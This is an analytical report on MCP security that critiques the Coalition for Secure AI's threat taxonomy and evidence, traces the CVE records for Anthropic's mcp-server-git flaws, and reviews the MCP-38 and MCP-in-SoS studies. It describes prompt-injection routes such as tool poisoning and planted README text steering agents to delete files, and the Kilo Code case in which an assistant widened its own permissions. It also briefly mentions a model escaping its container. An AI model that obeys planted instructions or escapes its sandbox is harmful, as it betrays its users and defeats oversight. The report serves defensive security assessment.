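MAESTRO covers AI agents of every kind, and a single author wrote its first version. *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security*, a paper from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), covers only agents that reach their tools through MCP. It lists 28 leads, editors and contributors, most of whom work for companies that build agents or sell products to protect them.

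### Who writes and who votes

CoSAI is an Open Project, OASIS Open's term for a programme it hosts to develop documents and code under open licences. According to Srinivasan and Rao (2026), it launched in July 2024 and had more than 45 partner organisations by April 2026, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, NVIDIA and Amazon. Srinivasan and Rao work at Anthropic and IBM and co-chair CoSAI's Technical Steering Committee.

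In its founding charter, CoSAI (2024) limits its work to security risks specific to AI systems, such as stolen models, poisoned training data and prompt injection. It excludes hallucinations, bias and the use of AI to write malware. The charter set up three workstreams, on the software supply chain, preparing defenders and governance. CoSAI later added a fourth, on secure design for agents, and this workstream wrote the MCP paper.

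Anyone may comment on a draft or report an error in CoSAI's public repositories. Under OASIS Open's *Open Project Rules* (2022), people who want to contribute text or code must first sign a licence agreement, as must any organisation they represent. Maintainers, who act as editors, decide which changes go in. According to the table of roles in OASIS Open's *OASIS Committee Operations Process*, the Technical Steering Committee then recommends the finished text for release, and the Project Governing Board approves it. The board must give contributors at least 14 days' notice before it decides. The rules for a release don't require outside reviewers or a check of the evidence, and a release is not an OASIS standard, which needs further approval.

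Participation is free, but sponsors hold most of the votes on the board. Each sponsor may appoint one voting member, and each technical committee sends one voting expert. CoSAI has one technical committee, so under these general rules only one vote doesn't come directly from a sponsor, and the person who casts it may work for a sponsor. David LaBianca of Google, one of the MCP paper's three editors, co-chairs the board, according to CoSAI's GitHub page.

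The board approved the paper on 8 January 2026, but the approved text still has an empty section headed "Status: Draft", probably left over from an earlier version. Anyone citing the paper can avoid confusion by including the version identifier from its cover, which begins 7ec1306f.

### Twelve categories and three tiers

The Coalition for Secure AI sorts threats to MCP deployments in two ways. Twelve categories, MCP-T1 to MCP-T12, describe what has gone wrong, usually a missing or faulty safeguard. Three tiers describe how much a threat depends on MCP:

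- Tier 1 has seven threats that the coalition considers new and due to MCP's design. One is tool poisoning, which works because the model reads the tools' descriptions when it chooses between them.
- Tier 2 has eight known threats that take a different form or get worse with MCP. One is approval fatigue, when users see so many requests for permission that they stop reading them.
- Tier 3 has nineteen threats that apply to software in general, such as the path traversal in the README example's file server.

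A security team could use the tiers to see which threats its existing tools and habits already cover. The table gives one threat from each category and the controls the coalition matches to that category.

| Category | One listed threat | Tier | Matching controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 Authentication and identity | An attacker impersonates a client or an agent | 1 | Agent identity, secure delegation |
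| T2 Access control | A server acts without the user's consent | 2 | Secure delegation, access control |
| T3 Input validation | Path traversal | 3 | Data sanitisation, guardrails, sandboxing |
| T4 Boundary between data and instructions | Tool poisoning | 1 | Input sanitisation, guardrails, context isolation |
| T5 Data protection | Theft or corruption of data | 3 | Sandboxing, access control, guardrails |
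| T6 Integrity checks | A malicious server has nearly the same name as a real one | 1 | Cryptographic checks of servers |
| T7 Sessions and transport | Someone intercepts the connection | 2 | Network and transport security |
| T8 Network isolation | One customer can reach another's data | 2 | Network security, sandboxing |
| T9 Trust and privilege | Developers rely on the model to use a powerful tool safely | 1 | Better design of tools and user interfaces |
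| T10 Resource limits | An attacker runs up the victim's bill | 2 | Network and transport security |
| T11 Supply chain and lifecycle | Staff run servers that nobody has authorised | 1 | Lifecycle governance |
| T12 Logging and monitoring | An agent does harm while appearing to follow a normal workflow | 2 | Logging, lifecycle governance |

The tiers contain 34 threats in total, although the figure in the abstract is "almost forty". Nine threats appear under more than one category, so the coalition's table has 44 entries. A count of findings by category can therefore include the same threat more than once.

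The numbers assigned to individual threats are also unreliable. The table lists number 8 as "Confused Deputy" in one row and as "Privilege Escalation", among the conventional threats, in the next. The text gives it a longer title that covers both. Prompt injection is number 11, but a cross-reference calls it number 12, which is the number for interception of the connection. A finding should therefore give the threat's name.

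Some attacks fit two of the named threats. The planted README counts as resource content poisoning, a Tier 1 threat, but it also fits the Tier 2 entry on prompt injection, which includes instructions embedded in resources. Two careful assessors could therefore disagree about whether the attack is specific to MCP.

### Where the server runs

The coalition describes three deployment patterns, because the same server needs different protection in different places. (The appendix numbers the third pattern 4.)

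In the all-local pattern, the client and the server share a machine. The small file server fits this pattern and would normally run with all of the developer's permissions. The coalition recommends putting such servers in a sandbox and warns that an ordinary software container is not a strong barrier. It also strongly recommends the stdio connection for them, because a malicious web page may be able to reach a local server that uses HTTP. That advice doesn't settle OX Security's later complaint about the command that starts a stdio server, because the only stdio-specific gap in the paper's table of missing controls concerns hijacked data streams.

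In the single-tenant pattern, a client connects to a remote server that only one customer uses. Both sides need to authenticate and encrypt the connection, and companies should keep a list of approved servers. In the multi-tenant pattern, several customers share a server, and the provider has to keep their data apart.

Some of the coalition's most practical advice is about tool design. A tool should have one clearly defined purpose and should not rely on the model to check input or enforce limits. A file tool built this way would reject a path outside the repository even if text in the README had led the model to request it. The coalition also advises that the server exchange a user's access token for a narrower one rather than pass it on to other services, so that the logs record who requested what.

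### The three cases behind the taxonomy

In the paper's abstract, the coalition refers to "multiple critical CVEs" and promises examples with links. The threat landscape section gives three cases and links to one CVE record. MITRE's *CVE-2025-5071* (2025) scores that flaw 8.8, which is high but not critical.

The flaw is in AI Engine, a WordPress plugin that lets agents manage a website. According to Wordfence's *100,000 WordPress Sites Affected by Privilege Escalation via MCP in AI Engine* (2025), the plugin let any logged-in user, even a subscriber, use its MCP functions to become an administrator. Setting a secret token didn't prevent this, because the plugin checked the token only if the user sent one. CoSAI's figure of over 100,000 affected sites includes every site with the plugin. The flaw was critical only where the owner had switched on the MCP module, which is off by default, and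 Wordfence doesn't estimate how many had.

The leak between Asana's customers is also less certain than it looks. CoSAI cites an article by the security company UpGuard (2025), which reports that the bug was probably present from the server's release on 1 May 2025 until Asana found it on 4 June. There was no indication that anyone had viewed the exposed data. UpGuard's article doesn't contain CoSAI's figure of up to 1,000 affected organisations. Security Boulevard's *SaaS Security Alert* (2025) attributes a similar estimate to Asana.

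In the remaining case, the researchers demonstrated a data leak through a support ticket using Supabase's software. Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) says there are no reports of customers suffering such a leak. Supabase has an obvious interest in saying so, but the demonstration doesn't contradict it. Supabase also calls the problem "not an MCP-specific vulnerability", since it arises wherever a language model uses tools. CoSAI contradicts its own source on this point by putting this type of attack in its MCP-specific tier.

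CoSAI's blog summary of the paper overstates the evidence further by calling all three cases "production incidents affecting real organizations". The sources describe one possible exposure, one flaw with no reported attack and one demonstration.

These cases illustrate access control (T2), the boundary between data and instructions (T4) and isolation (T8). Most other categories rest on the contributors' judgement. None of the three cases is a failure to validate input (T3), although such failures caused most of the MCP vulnerabilities that He and colleagues counted. The coalition defines all its conventional threats in the appendix, so a reader who stops at the main text could miss the definitions of the flaws that appear most often in the records.

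The coalition does not rank the threats by frequency or harm. It describes the consequences of each category in words, calling those of unchecked input "potentially catastrophic", but gives no scores or rates. It expects teams to set priorities according to their own deployment. This is reasonable for harm, which depends on what a server can access, but less helpful for frequency, because a team with one server has almost no data of its own.

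Supabase's experience also casts doubt on guardrails, which the coalition lists among the defences for T4. Supabase tried wrapping query results in warnings to the model and using other models to detect dangerous content, but found that these measures only reduced the risk. It now advises developers never to connect an agent to real customer data.

### Whether MCP needs its own threat model

The coalition argues that general frameworks such as MITRE ATLAS, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and MAESTRO are good but insufficient for MCP. One reason it gives is that they assume components behave predictably, whereas MCP puts a language model at the centre of security decisions.

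This is a fair objection to STRIDE but a poor one to MAESTRO, which Huang wrote because agents don't behave like ordinary components. The objection also isn't specific to MCP, because an agent that calls its tools without the protocol has a language model in the same position.

The rest of the argument is about the protocol itself. Clients and servers have to authenticate each other, the available tools can change while the system runs, independent providers supply those tools, and long conversations require session management. The last point is much weaker now that MCP no longer has sessions, but the others still apply. For example, a developer might approve the file server, and a later update might add a tool that sends files to an outside address. Someone working through MAESTRO's fifty threats might classify this as a supply chain threat, but would probably have to think of the attack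 unaided. CoSAI's list includes it directly, as an update attack that swaps in malicious code or adds unapproved capabilities after the user trusts the server.

It is unknown how much the taxonomy adds in practice, because the paper doesn't apply MAESTRO or ATLAS to an MCP deployment to show which threats they would miss. The coalition counts 19 of the 34 threats as conventional, and a general method should find most of those. The taxonomy works better as a supplement to a general method, covering the connections between clients and servers, especially as its scope excludes most questions about the model's behaviour.

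### Other work on agents

The paper is part of a larger set of guidance. CoSAI's *News & Blogs* lists principles for secure agents from July 2025. According to Srinivasan and Rao, the principles require that agents have access only for a particular purpose, and that technical controls enforce the limits, not written policy alone. In November 2025, CoSAI published guides to incident response and to signing AI models, according to OASIS Open's *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Two Actionable Frameworks for AI Model Signing* (2025). A signature lets users check that nobody has altered a model since its publisher signed it, but a malicious publisher can sign a malicious model.

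CoSAI also maintains a Risk Map, which links assets, risks and controls across four layers: data, infrastructure, model and application. It covers AI systems in general and could help an assessor find risks outside the MCP connection. Google donated data from its Secure AI Framework to CoSAI in September 2025, so the Risk Map and Google's framework may not be independent sources when they agree about a risk.

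In May 2026, CoSAI published the deeper treatment of agent identity promised in the MCP paper, announcing it in *Coalition for Secure AI Unveils New Agentic Identity and Security Research* (2026). Later that month, it published a framework for dividing responsibility between AI vendors and their customers. In August, it published an article on sandboxing that begins with a model's escape from its container, an example taken from a footnote in Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview. The example is useful, but the evidence comes from a member company's own document.

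Srinivasan and Rao use stronger cases than the MCP paper does. In CVE-2025-11445, a flaw in the coding assistant Kilo Code, instructions in a README could make the assistant edit its own configuration, permit git commands it had previously blocked, and publish altered code without asking. This is close to the README example, and CoSAI's answer is that nobody should be able to change an agent's permissions through natural language. The CVE record suggests that there was a bug to fix, although Srinivasan and Rao write that there was "no code bug to find". Developers can change a product that lets a model widen its own permissions.

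The coalition's other agent case was a real breach in August 2025, when attackers used access tokens stolen from the Drift chatbot platform to query the Salesforce data of more than 700 organisations over ten days. By the coalition's account, every request looked like normal Drift activity. The breach is good evidence for using short-lived credentials and monitoring what agents do, but weaker evidence about how agents behave, because the attackers operated the connection themselves.

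Srinivasan and Rao concede that CoSAI's guidance on coding assistants is "principled rather than prescriptive". CoSAI has also started two groups on more detailed controls, one on reviewing AI-written code and one on gateways that every tool call would have to pass through. A gateway would help with malicious skills, which can bypass MCP by running their own commands.

### What vendors know and what they sell

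The contributors work for companies that make or use the software, which gives them knowledge that is hard to get elsewhere. Anthropic, which created MCP, supplied an editor and two contributors, and the coalition worked with the protocol's maintainers. Some of the resulting text is unflattering to Anthropic. The coalition writes that MCP has no built-in support for fine-grained authorisation, sets no limits on resource use, and has a "fundamental architectural flaw" in how readily its parts trust one another. Like other vendors' admissions, these statements deserve considerable weight, and readers can compare them with the public specification.

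The coalition's breadth is easy to overstate. OASIS Open's press release, *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Extensive Taxonomy for Model Context Protocol Security* (2026), credits contributions from sponsors and partners and names ten premier sponsors. The taxonomy paper lists no contributors from five of them (EY, Meta, Microsoft, Snyk and Zscaler). The press release describes CoSAI as a meeting place for industry, government and academia, but none of the paper's 28 listed contributors gives a university or government body as an affiliation, and six work for IBM.

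A vendor's interest is more likely to affect recommendations than technical descriptions. The coalition writes that organisations "must" run MCP clients and servers in trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a processor that even the machine's operator cannot read. It gives Intel's and AMD's technologies as examples, and an Intel employee co-leads the workstream. This doesn't prove that Intel's interest shaped the requirement, and such hardware does protect against a dishonest operator. But the coalition admits that the hardware can't protect against vulnerabilities in the server's own code. The hardware would not have prevented any of the three cases in the paper, and it would not stop a file server with a missing path check from returning a private key.

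Interest may also influence who has to do the work. The paper is mainly for people who build, deploy and connect to MCP servers, and it lists the protocol's maintainers as a "longer term" audience, so most of the immediate tasks go to customers and developers. OX Security wanted one change to the official development kits and would have started with Anthropic. CoSAI's order has a practical case, because companies have to protect the servers they run today.

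People raised such doubts as soon as CoSAI launched. ITPro's *Transparency is “vital” in big tech’s new coalition on AI safety* quoted experts who wanted certain concerns settled. OASIS's rules address some of these concerns by requiring public repositories and archived discussions, which let outsiders trace how a passage changed. But this openness doesn't give outsiders a vote or access to the incident data that member companies keep private.

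A newer proposal from another vendor-led group addresses that second problem. In August 2026, members of NVIDIA's Open Secure AI Alliance published plans for a confidential exchange of reports on AI security incidents and near misses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*. The draft calls for independent governance so that no single vendor can control the findings. If companies contribute and the exchange publishes usable counts, CoSAI could begin to rank its threats by how often they occur.

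## One set of flaws compared across the sources

The careless file server and the planted README have a close real-world counterpart in Anthropic's mcp-server-git, an MCP server that agents use to read, search and change Git repositories. Cyata, a company that sells security for agents, reported flaws in the server to Anthropic in June and July 2025, and GitHub published three CVE records on 17 December. Almost every kind of source either covers these flaws or has a category for them.

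### The flaws in each source

Each CVE record describes a missing check:

- CVE-2025-68143, the `git_init` flaw: the tool that creates repositories accepted any directory the server could reach. The maintainers removed the tool, according to MITRE's *mcp-server-git's unrestricted git_init tool allows repository creation at arbitrary filesystem locations* (2025).
- CVE-2025-68144, the `git_diff` flaw: two tools passed a user's values straight to the git program, which could treat them as options and overwrite a file. The record is MITRE's *CVE-2025-68144* (2025).
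- CVE-2025-68145, the repository-limit flaw: an operator could confine the server to one repository at start-up, but the server didn't compare later requests with that limit. The record is MITRE's *mcp-server-git has missing path validation when using --repository flag* (2025).

The finder's account, Cyata's *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic’s Official Git MCP Server*, begins with prompt injection. Cyata claims that someone who plants text in a README or a web page could get an agent to delete files or read private ones. If the agent can also write files by other means, the attacker could run code. None of the CVE records mentions prompt injection or the combination with other means of writing files.

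The page *mcp-server-git* on piwheels, an index of Python packages, lists release dates but no reasons for updating. Copies of GitHub's advisories include OSV's *mcp-server-git's unrestricted git_init tool allows repository creation at arbitrary filesystem locations* (2025) and CIRCL's *GHSA-j22h-9j4x-23w5* (2025). GCVE's *CVE-2025-68143* (2025) and *CVE-2025-68145* (2025) contain the NVD's data.

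| Source | Dates | Severity | Weakness type | Affected versions | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyata | Reports from June 2025, CVEs in December | No scores | Described in words | Before 2025.12.18 | The first fix, in September |
| piwheels | Releases on 25 September and 18 December 2025 | None | None | None | Any mention of security |
| GitHub advisories | 17 December 2025, edited on 20 December | Moderate | CWE-22 (path traversal) for two, CWE-88 (argument injection) for `git_diff` | Before 2025.9.25 for `git_init`, before 2025.12.18 for the others | Prompt injection |
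| CVE records | 17 December 2025 | Medium: 6.5, 6.3 and 6.4 | The same | Before 2025.9.25 for `git_init`, before 2025.12.17 for the others | Prompt injection, and the right version number for two flaws |
| NVD | Copied on 17 December 2025, scored later | 8.8 high, 7.1 high and 9.1 critical | GitHub's types | Much as in GitHub's advisories | How the flaws combine |
| MAESTRO, version 1 | 2025 | None | Layer 3 or Layer 7 | None | Any named flaw |
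| CoSAI's MCP paper | January 2026 | In words only | T3, input validation | None | These three flaws |

Neither framework names these flaws, so the last two rows classify them using the frameworks' definitions. An assessor using MAESTRO could treat the server as part of the agent framework (Layer 3) or treat its abuse as tool misuse (Layer 7). In CoSAI's taxonomy, the missing checks fall under T3, and the planted text that exploits them falls under T4, which covers the boundary between data and instructions.

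The CVE records make the process look much faster than it was. GitHub reserved the identifiers on 15 December and published the records two days later. By Cyata's timeline, 176 days passed between the first report and publication. Anthropic marked that report "informative" after a day, reopened it in July when Cyata sent stronger findings, and accepted it in September. The maintainers released the version without `git_init` on 25 September, 83 days before anyone published the reason. Mosk uses the gap between reservation and publication as a lower bound on the time from discovery to disclosure. Here that bound would be two days, which is correct but almost no use for estimating the real delay.

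The version numbers also conflict. Two CVE records give 2025.12.17 as the upcoming version to install, but piwheels lists no such release. By 20 December, GitHub's advisories had the correct number, 2025.12.18. GitHub also wrote the CVE record for the repository-limit flaw, but GCVE's October 2026 copy of that record still had the old number. The CVE Program's rules do not allow a CNA's advisory to contradict its CVE record. The mistake hardly matters to users, because there was no release between the two versions, but it helps identify copies of the uncorrected text.

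Even version 2025.12.18 is no longer a safe minimum. OSV's *GHSA-vjqx-cfc4-9h6v* (2026) describes another path traversal in the same package, which the maintainers fixed in version 2026.1.14.

Product names cause more trouble for scanners. The CVE records list the product as "servers" and the vendor as "modelcontextprotocol". NIST's CPE name gives the vendor as "lfprojects" and covers the whole collection of reference servers, so a scanner that relies on it could flag servers without these flaws. Neither name includes "Anthropic" or "mcp-server-git". Two OSV entries differ as a result. *CVE-2025-68145* (2025), built from the CVE record and NIST's data, lists versions up to 0.6.2, some from servers written in another language, and none from 2025. *PYSEC-2026-1623* (2026), which comes from the Python advisory database, lists all 13 affected releases of the right package.

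### Are all three flaws critical?

In their MCP dataset, He and colleagues call all three flaws critical. GitHub rates all three medium, and NIST rates one critical and two high. NIST's scores came too late for the dataset, which covers disclosures up to February 2026. GCVE's *CVE-2025-68144* (2025) shows the `git_diff` flaw still awaiting analysis at the NVD. The change history in Arawa's *CVE-2025-68144* (2025) dates NIST's score for it to 14 April 2026. NIST announced its new priorities the next day, and a small MCP server would probably not have qualified under them.

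GitHub used CVSS version 4, which rates harm to the vulnerable system separately from harm to other systems. It recorded no harm to the server itself and assigned all the damage to other systems, where version 4 gives it less weight. NIST used version 3.1 and treated the damage as falling under the same security authority as the server. GitHub's scoring makes sense if the developer's files are a separate system from the server, and NIST's makes sense if the server and the files belong to the same machine and user. The disagreement over EchoLeak is much the same.

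NIST's only critical rating depends on one further answer. For the repository-limit flaw, NIST judged that the attack needs no action by a user:

- exploitability: 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 3.9
- impact: 6.42 × (1 − 0.44 × 0.44) ≈ 5.2
- score: 3.9 + 5.2 = 9.1

For the other two flaws, NIST judged that a user must take part, which changes the last factor in the first line from 0.85 to 0.62. The same judgment would give the repository-limit flaw a score of 8.1, which is high. GitHub assumed some user involvement for all three flaws, which seems more consistent because an agent normally calls these tools while working on a user's request.

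The critical rating is easy to miss on the NVD page. The version 4 view in NVD's *CVE-2025-68145* shows only GitHub's score of 6.4 and a note that NIST has not provided an assessment.

Press coverage may explain some of the dataset's numbers. In January 2026, before NIST had scored the `git_diff` flaw, The Hacker News (2026) printed version 3 scores of 8.8, 8.1 and 7.1 without naming a source for them. It also swapped GitHub's version 4 scores between the `git_diff` and repository-limit flaws. If it swapped their version 3 scores too, the correct order would be 8.8, 7.1 and 8.1. The 8.8 and 7.1 match NIST's later scores, and the formula gives 8.1 for the repository-limit flaw when a user must take part. The reference list of He and colleagues also contains an 8.1, which appears in neither the CVE records nor the NVD. They probably took it from this article or its source.

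Cyata achieved code execution by combining flaws, so the critical label would fit the combination but not each flaw. Cyata's steps don't use the `git_diff` flaw, and they require a second way to write files. He and colleagues also present the `git_diff` flaw as command injection that lets an attacker run shell commands, but the CVE record describes only overwritten files, and Cyata claims no more than that for this flaw.

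If GitHub's ratings were used for all three flaws, the share of flaws in the dataset rated critical or high would fall from 87.5% (21 of 24) to 75% (18 of 24). With NIST's ratings, that share would be unchanged, but the number of critical flaws would drop from 14 to 12.

### Which sources are independent

Many web pages describe these flaws, but few of them contain anything their authors found out for themselves. The chain is roughly as follows:

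- Cyata reported the flaws to Anthropic.
  - The maintainers accepted the reports, changed the code and published advisories.
    - GitHub added the advisories to its database. CIRCL, the Python advisory database and GitLab's *CVE-2025-68144* (2025) carry the same text.
    - GitHub wrote the CVE records, which cite the advisories.
      - The NVD copied the records, and NIST later added scores and product names.
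      - Tenable's *CVE-2025-68144* (2025), INCIBE's *CVE-2025-68144* (2025), Debian's *CVE-2025-68143* and CERT.hr's *CVE-2025-68145* repeat the records' descriptions.
  - Cyata published its own account, and The Hacker News reported on it.
    - He and colleagues combined the CVE records with scores that probably came from the press.

Information about the `git_init` flaw went from GitHub to the NVD, although GitHub often imports entries from the NVD. GitHub published its advisory at 19:49 UTC and the CVE record at 22:09, and the NVD entry followed at 23:16.

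Several copies lost information. INCIBE lists the weakness type of the `git_diff` flaw as "Unavailable / Other", although the CVE record includes one. CERT.hr shows a base score of 0.0 for the repository-limit flaw, apparently because the NVD had no score yet. A reader could conclude that the flaw is harmless, but NIST later rated it 9.1.

The number of independent sources depends on the claim. Two parties confirmed that the flaws exist. Cyata found them, and the maintainers had to locate them in the code to repair them. The code is public, so anyone can check the flaws and the repairs. There are two documented opinions on severity, GitHub's and NIST's. Only CISA's assessment covers whether attackers have used the flaws. It was made less than a day after publication and lists no known exploitation. Citing Tenable, Debian and GitLab as well would add no evidence.

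### Why the frameworks and the records differ

CoSAI classifies 15 of its 34 threats as either new with MCP or changed by it. By contrast, two-thirds of the flaws in the MCP dataset are command injection, path traversal or remote code execution, and only 2.3% of the OpenClaw advisories concern the context window.

Vulnerability records may miss problems that have no specific software version to fix. If so, prompt injection should turn up behind ordinary-looking records and be more common in sources that don't require a patch. The evidence supports both predictions fairly well. The three Git records look like routine input errors, but the finder's report describes an agent that follows planted text. The advisories that Shifat and colleagues reread and the *ACaM* audits also support this explanation.

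By contrast, He et al. write that attackers can exploit server bugs directly, without a language model. That is true of a server that accepts requests from strangers. But in the set-up Cyata describes, the Git server runs on the developer's machine and receives requests from the agent, so an outsider would normally have to influence the model first.

The other explanation is that the frameworks give too much weight to attacks that seldom happen. If so, attacks through a model's instructions should be rare in incident reports too, and the frameworks' examples should mostly be demonstrations. CoSAI's three cases and users' reports about OpenClaw give this some support. None of the three cases is a confirmed prompt injection attack on a real victim, and access control was the largest category in the OpenClaw reports.

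Incident reports are also incomplete, because a developer whose key leaks may never learn that a README was the cause. A small number of reported attacks could therefore mean either that attacks are rare or that many go unrecognized.

The evidence favours the first explanation for why prompt injection is so scarce in vulnerability records, but it doesn't establish how often attackers use prompt injection. Both explanations could be right, since records could miss a threat that is also rare. Deciding between them would require counting attempted and successful attacks by route in logs from a defined group of agents, and vendors hold most such logs.

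The records describe the checks missing from the Git server, and the frameworks describe how an attacker could reach those flaws, so the disagreement matters less than it seems. A maintainer can act on the records alone, but a company that runs the server needs both, because the server's next flaw may not have a record yet.

### MCP-38: a taxonomy with an evidence filter

In *MCP-38*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) try to connect threat frameworks with evidence. They derived their taxonomy of 38 threats to MCP systems in four phases.

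They first divided MCP into four surfaces: the user's interaction with the agent, the client, the protocol and the server. For each, they asked what an attacker could control, inject, forge or exhaust. They compared the resulting candidates with two OWASP lists, MITRE ATT&CK and earlier academic work on MCP. They gave a candidate its own number if existing categories either omitted it or described it without enough detail about MCP. They merged candidates with the same cause and surface, and split those that needed different countermeasures.

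A candidate threat passed the third phase only if there was documented evidence that someone had carried out the attack, in a laboratory or in real use. The evidence came from CVE records, published advisories, researchers' demonstrations and reports about registries of MCP servers. The last phase sorted the remaining threats into five groups by the kind of countermeasure they need. Each threat also has a STRIDE category and a place in the OWASP lists, so a team that already uses either can match its findings to these threats.

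The filter improves on a list built from judgement alone, but it is easy to pass. One successful attack in a laboratory counts as much as a hundred attacks on customers, so passing shows that a threat is possible but not how often it occurs. Shen and colleagues name only one CVE, the mcp-remote flaw, as their evidence from the NVD.

The stated origins of some threats don't show that they passed the filter. For four of the first six entries (identity spoofing, replay attacks, privilege escalation and failed separation of customers), the stated origins refer to other threat lists, official warnings or properties of the protocol, and mention no attack. Evidence for these threats may well exist. Asana's leak between customers, for example, would illustrate failed separation. But an assessor should look for the evidence behind an entry and not assume that being listed is enough.

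The mapping also means that MCP-38 and OWASP may not be independent evidence of a threat they both list, since Shen and colleagues may have taken it from OWASP.

### MCP-in-SoS: from code to risk scores

Kumar, Srikanteswara and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-in-SoS*, analysed the code of 222 public GitHub repositories that contain MCP servers written in Python. They used CodeQL and Joern to search the code for known error patterns, and ran a Cisco scanner on some of the repositories. Their process also included a check assisted by a language model.

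The researchers assigned each finding a CWE weakness type, then linked the types to CAPEC, MITRE's catalogue of common attack patterns. Path traversal, for example, is linked to attacks on software that doesn't check file paths. CWE describes how likely attackers are to exploit a weakness, its consequences and how it gets into software. CAPEC adds the typical severity of an attack and its likelihood of success. The researchers combined this information into a risk score for each weakness type. They then scored each repository using these risk scores and how often each type appeared.

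Kumar and colleagues found at least one mapped weakness in 191 of the 222 repositories (86.0%), and most repositories received a high or very high risk rating. Protocol-related weaknesses often occurred together with weaknesses in tools, resources or prompts, which they interpret as a sign that multi-stage attacks are possible. But two weaknesses in the same repository can't necessarily be combined in an attack, so each multi-stage attack would need to be demonstrated.

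Unlike a count of CVE records, the 86% is a share of the repositories checked, and it includes servers that nobody had reported. But the programs flag candidate weaknesses, some of which may be false alarms. If they flagged every repository with a real weakness and half of those without one, the true share would be (0.86 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 72%. The 86% also describes repositories rather than installed servers, and some repositories may have hardly any users.

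The risk scores don show how often attackers target MCP servers, because the likelihoods come from general catalogues. A path traversal in an MCP server gets the same likelihood as one in any other program. Kumar and colleagues also exclude the effects of prompt injection on the model, although their hypothetical attacker uses misleading text to steer an agent towards a vulnerable tool. In effect, they assume that the steering works and examine what the server would then allow. This is a sensible way to test a server, but it leaves out the steering, which is half of the attack that Cyata described.

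### Grading three claims

The Git server can be used to grade three kinds of claim that assessors often make about agents.

| Claim | Source it needs | Best evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flaw exists: mcp-server-git before 2025.12.18 ignored its repository limit | A record that names versions, with confirmation from the maintainer or the code | Cyata's report, the maintainers' fix and the public code | Established |
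| The flaw is common: many MCP servers fail to check paths | A defined sample that someone examined in the same way throughout, with a known rate of false alarms | The 222 repositories of Kumar and colleagues | Suggested, not measured |
| A threat is plausible: text in a README could make an agent delete files through the server | Expert reasoning or a demonstration that covers every step | Cyata's account | Well supported |

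The first claim would keep its grade without the NVD, because NIST's later score measures how severe the flaws are, not whether they exist. The grade would drop if Cyata's report were the only source, the maintainers had rejected it and nobody could inspect the code, as is usually the case with a hosted agent.

The three Git flaws can't support the second claim, however serious they are. The five path traversals among the 24 flaws in the MCP dataset can't support it either, because nobody knows how many servers researchers examined to find them. The 86% figure comes closer to supporting it but covers every type of weakness. To raise the grade, researchers would have to report the share of servers with path traversal and confirm a random sample of the findings by hand.

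For the third claim, a framework entry is enough to justify looking into the threat, and Cyata's work on this particular server is better evidence. Neither shows that anyone has suffered such an attack. That fourth claim would need an incident report with logs that connect the text in the README to the deleted files. EPSS scores can't support it because they are forecasts of exploitation, not records of it. In October 2026, EPSS put the chance of exploitation within 30 days at about 8% for the `git_init` flaw and about 7% for the repository-limit flaw, according to GCVE data.
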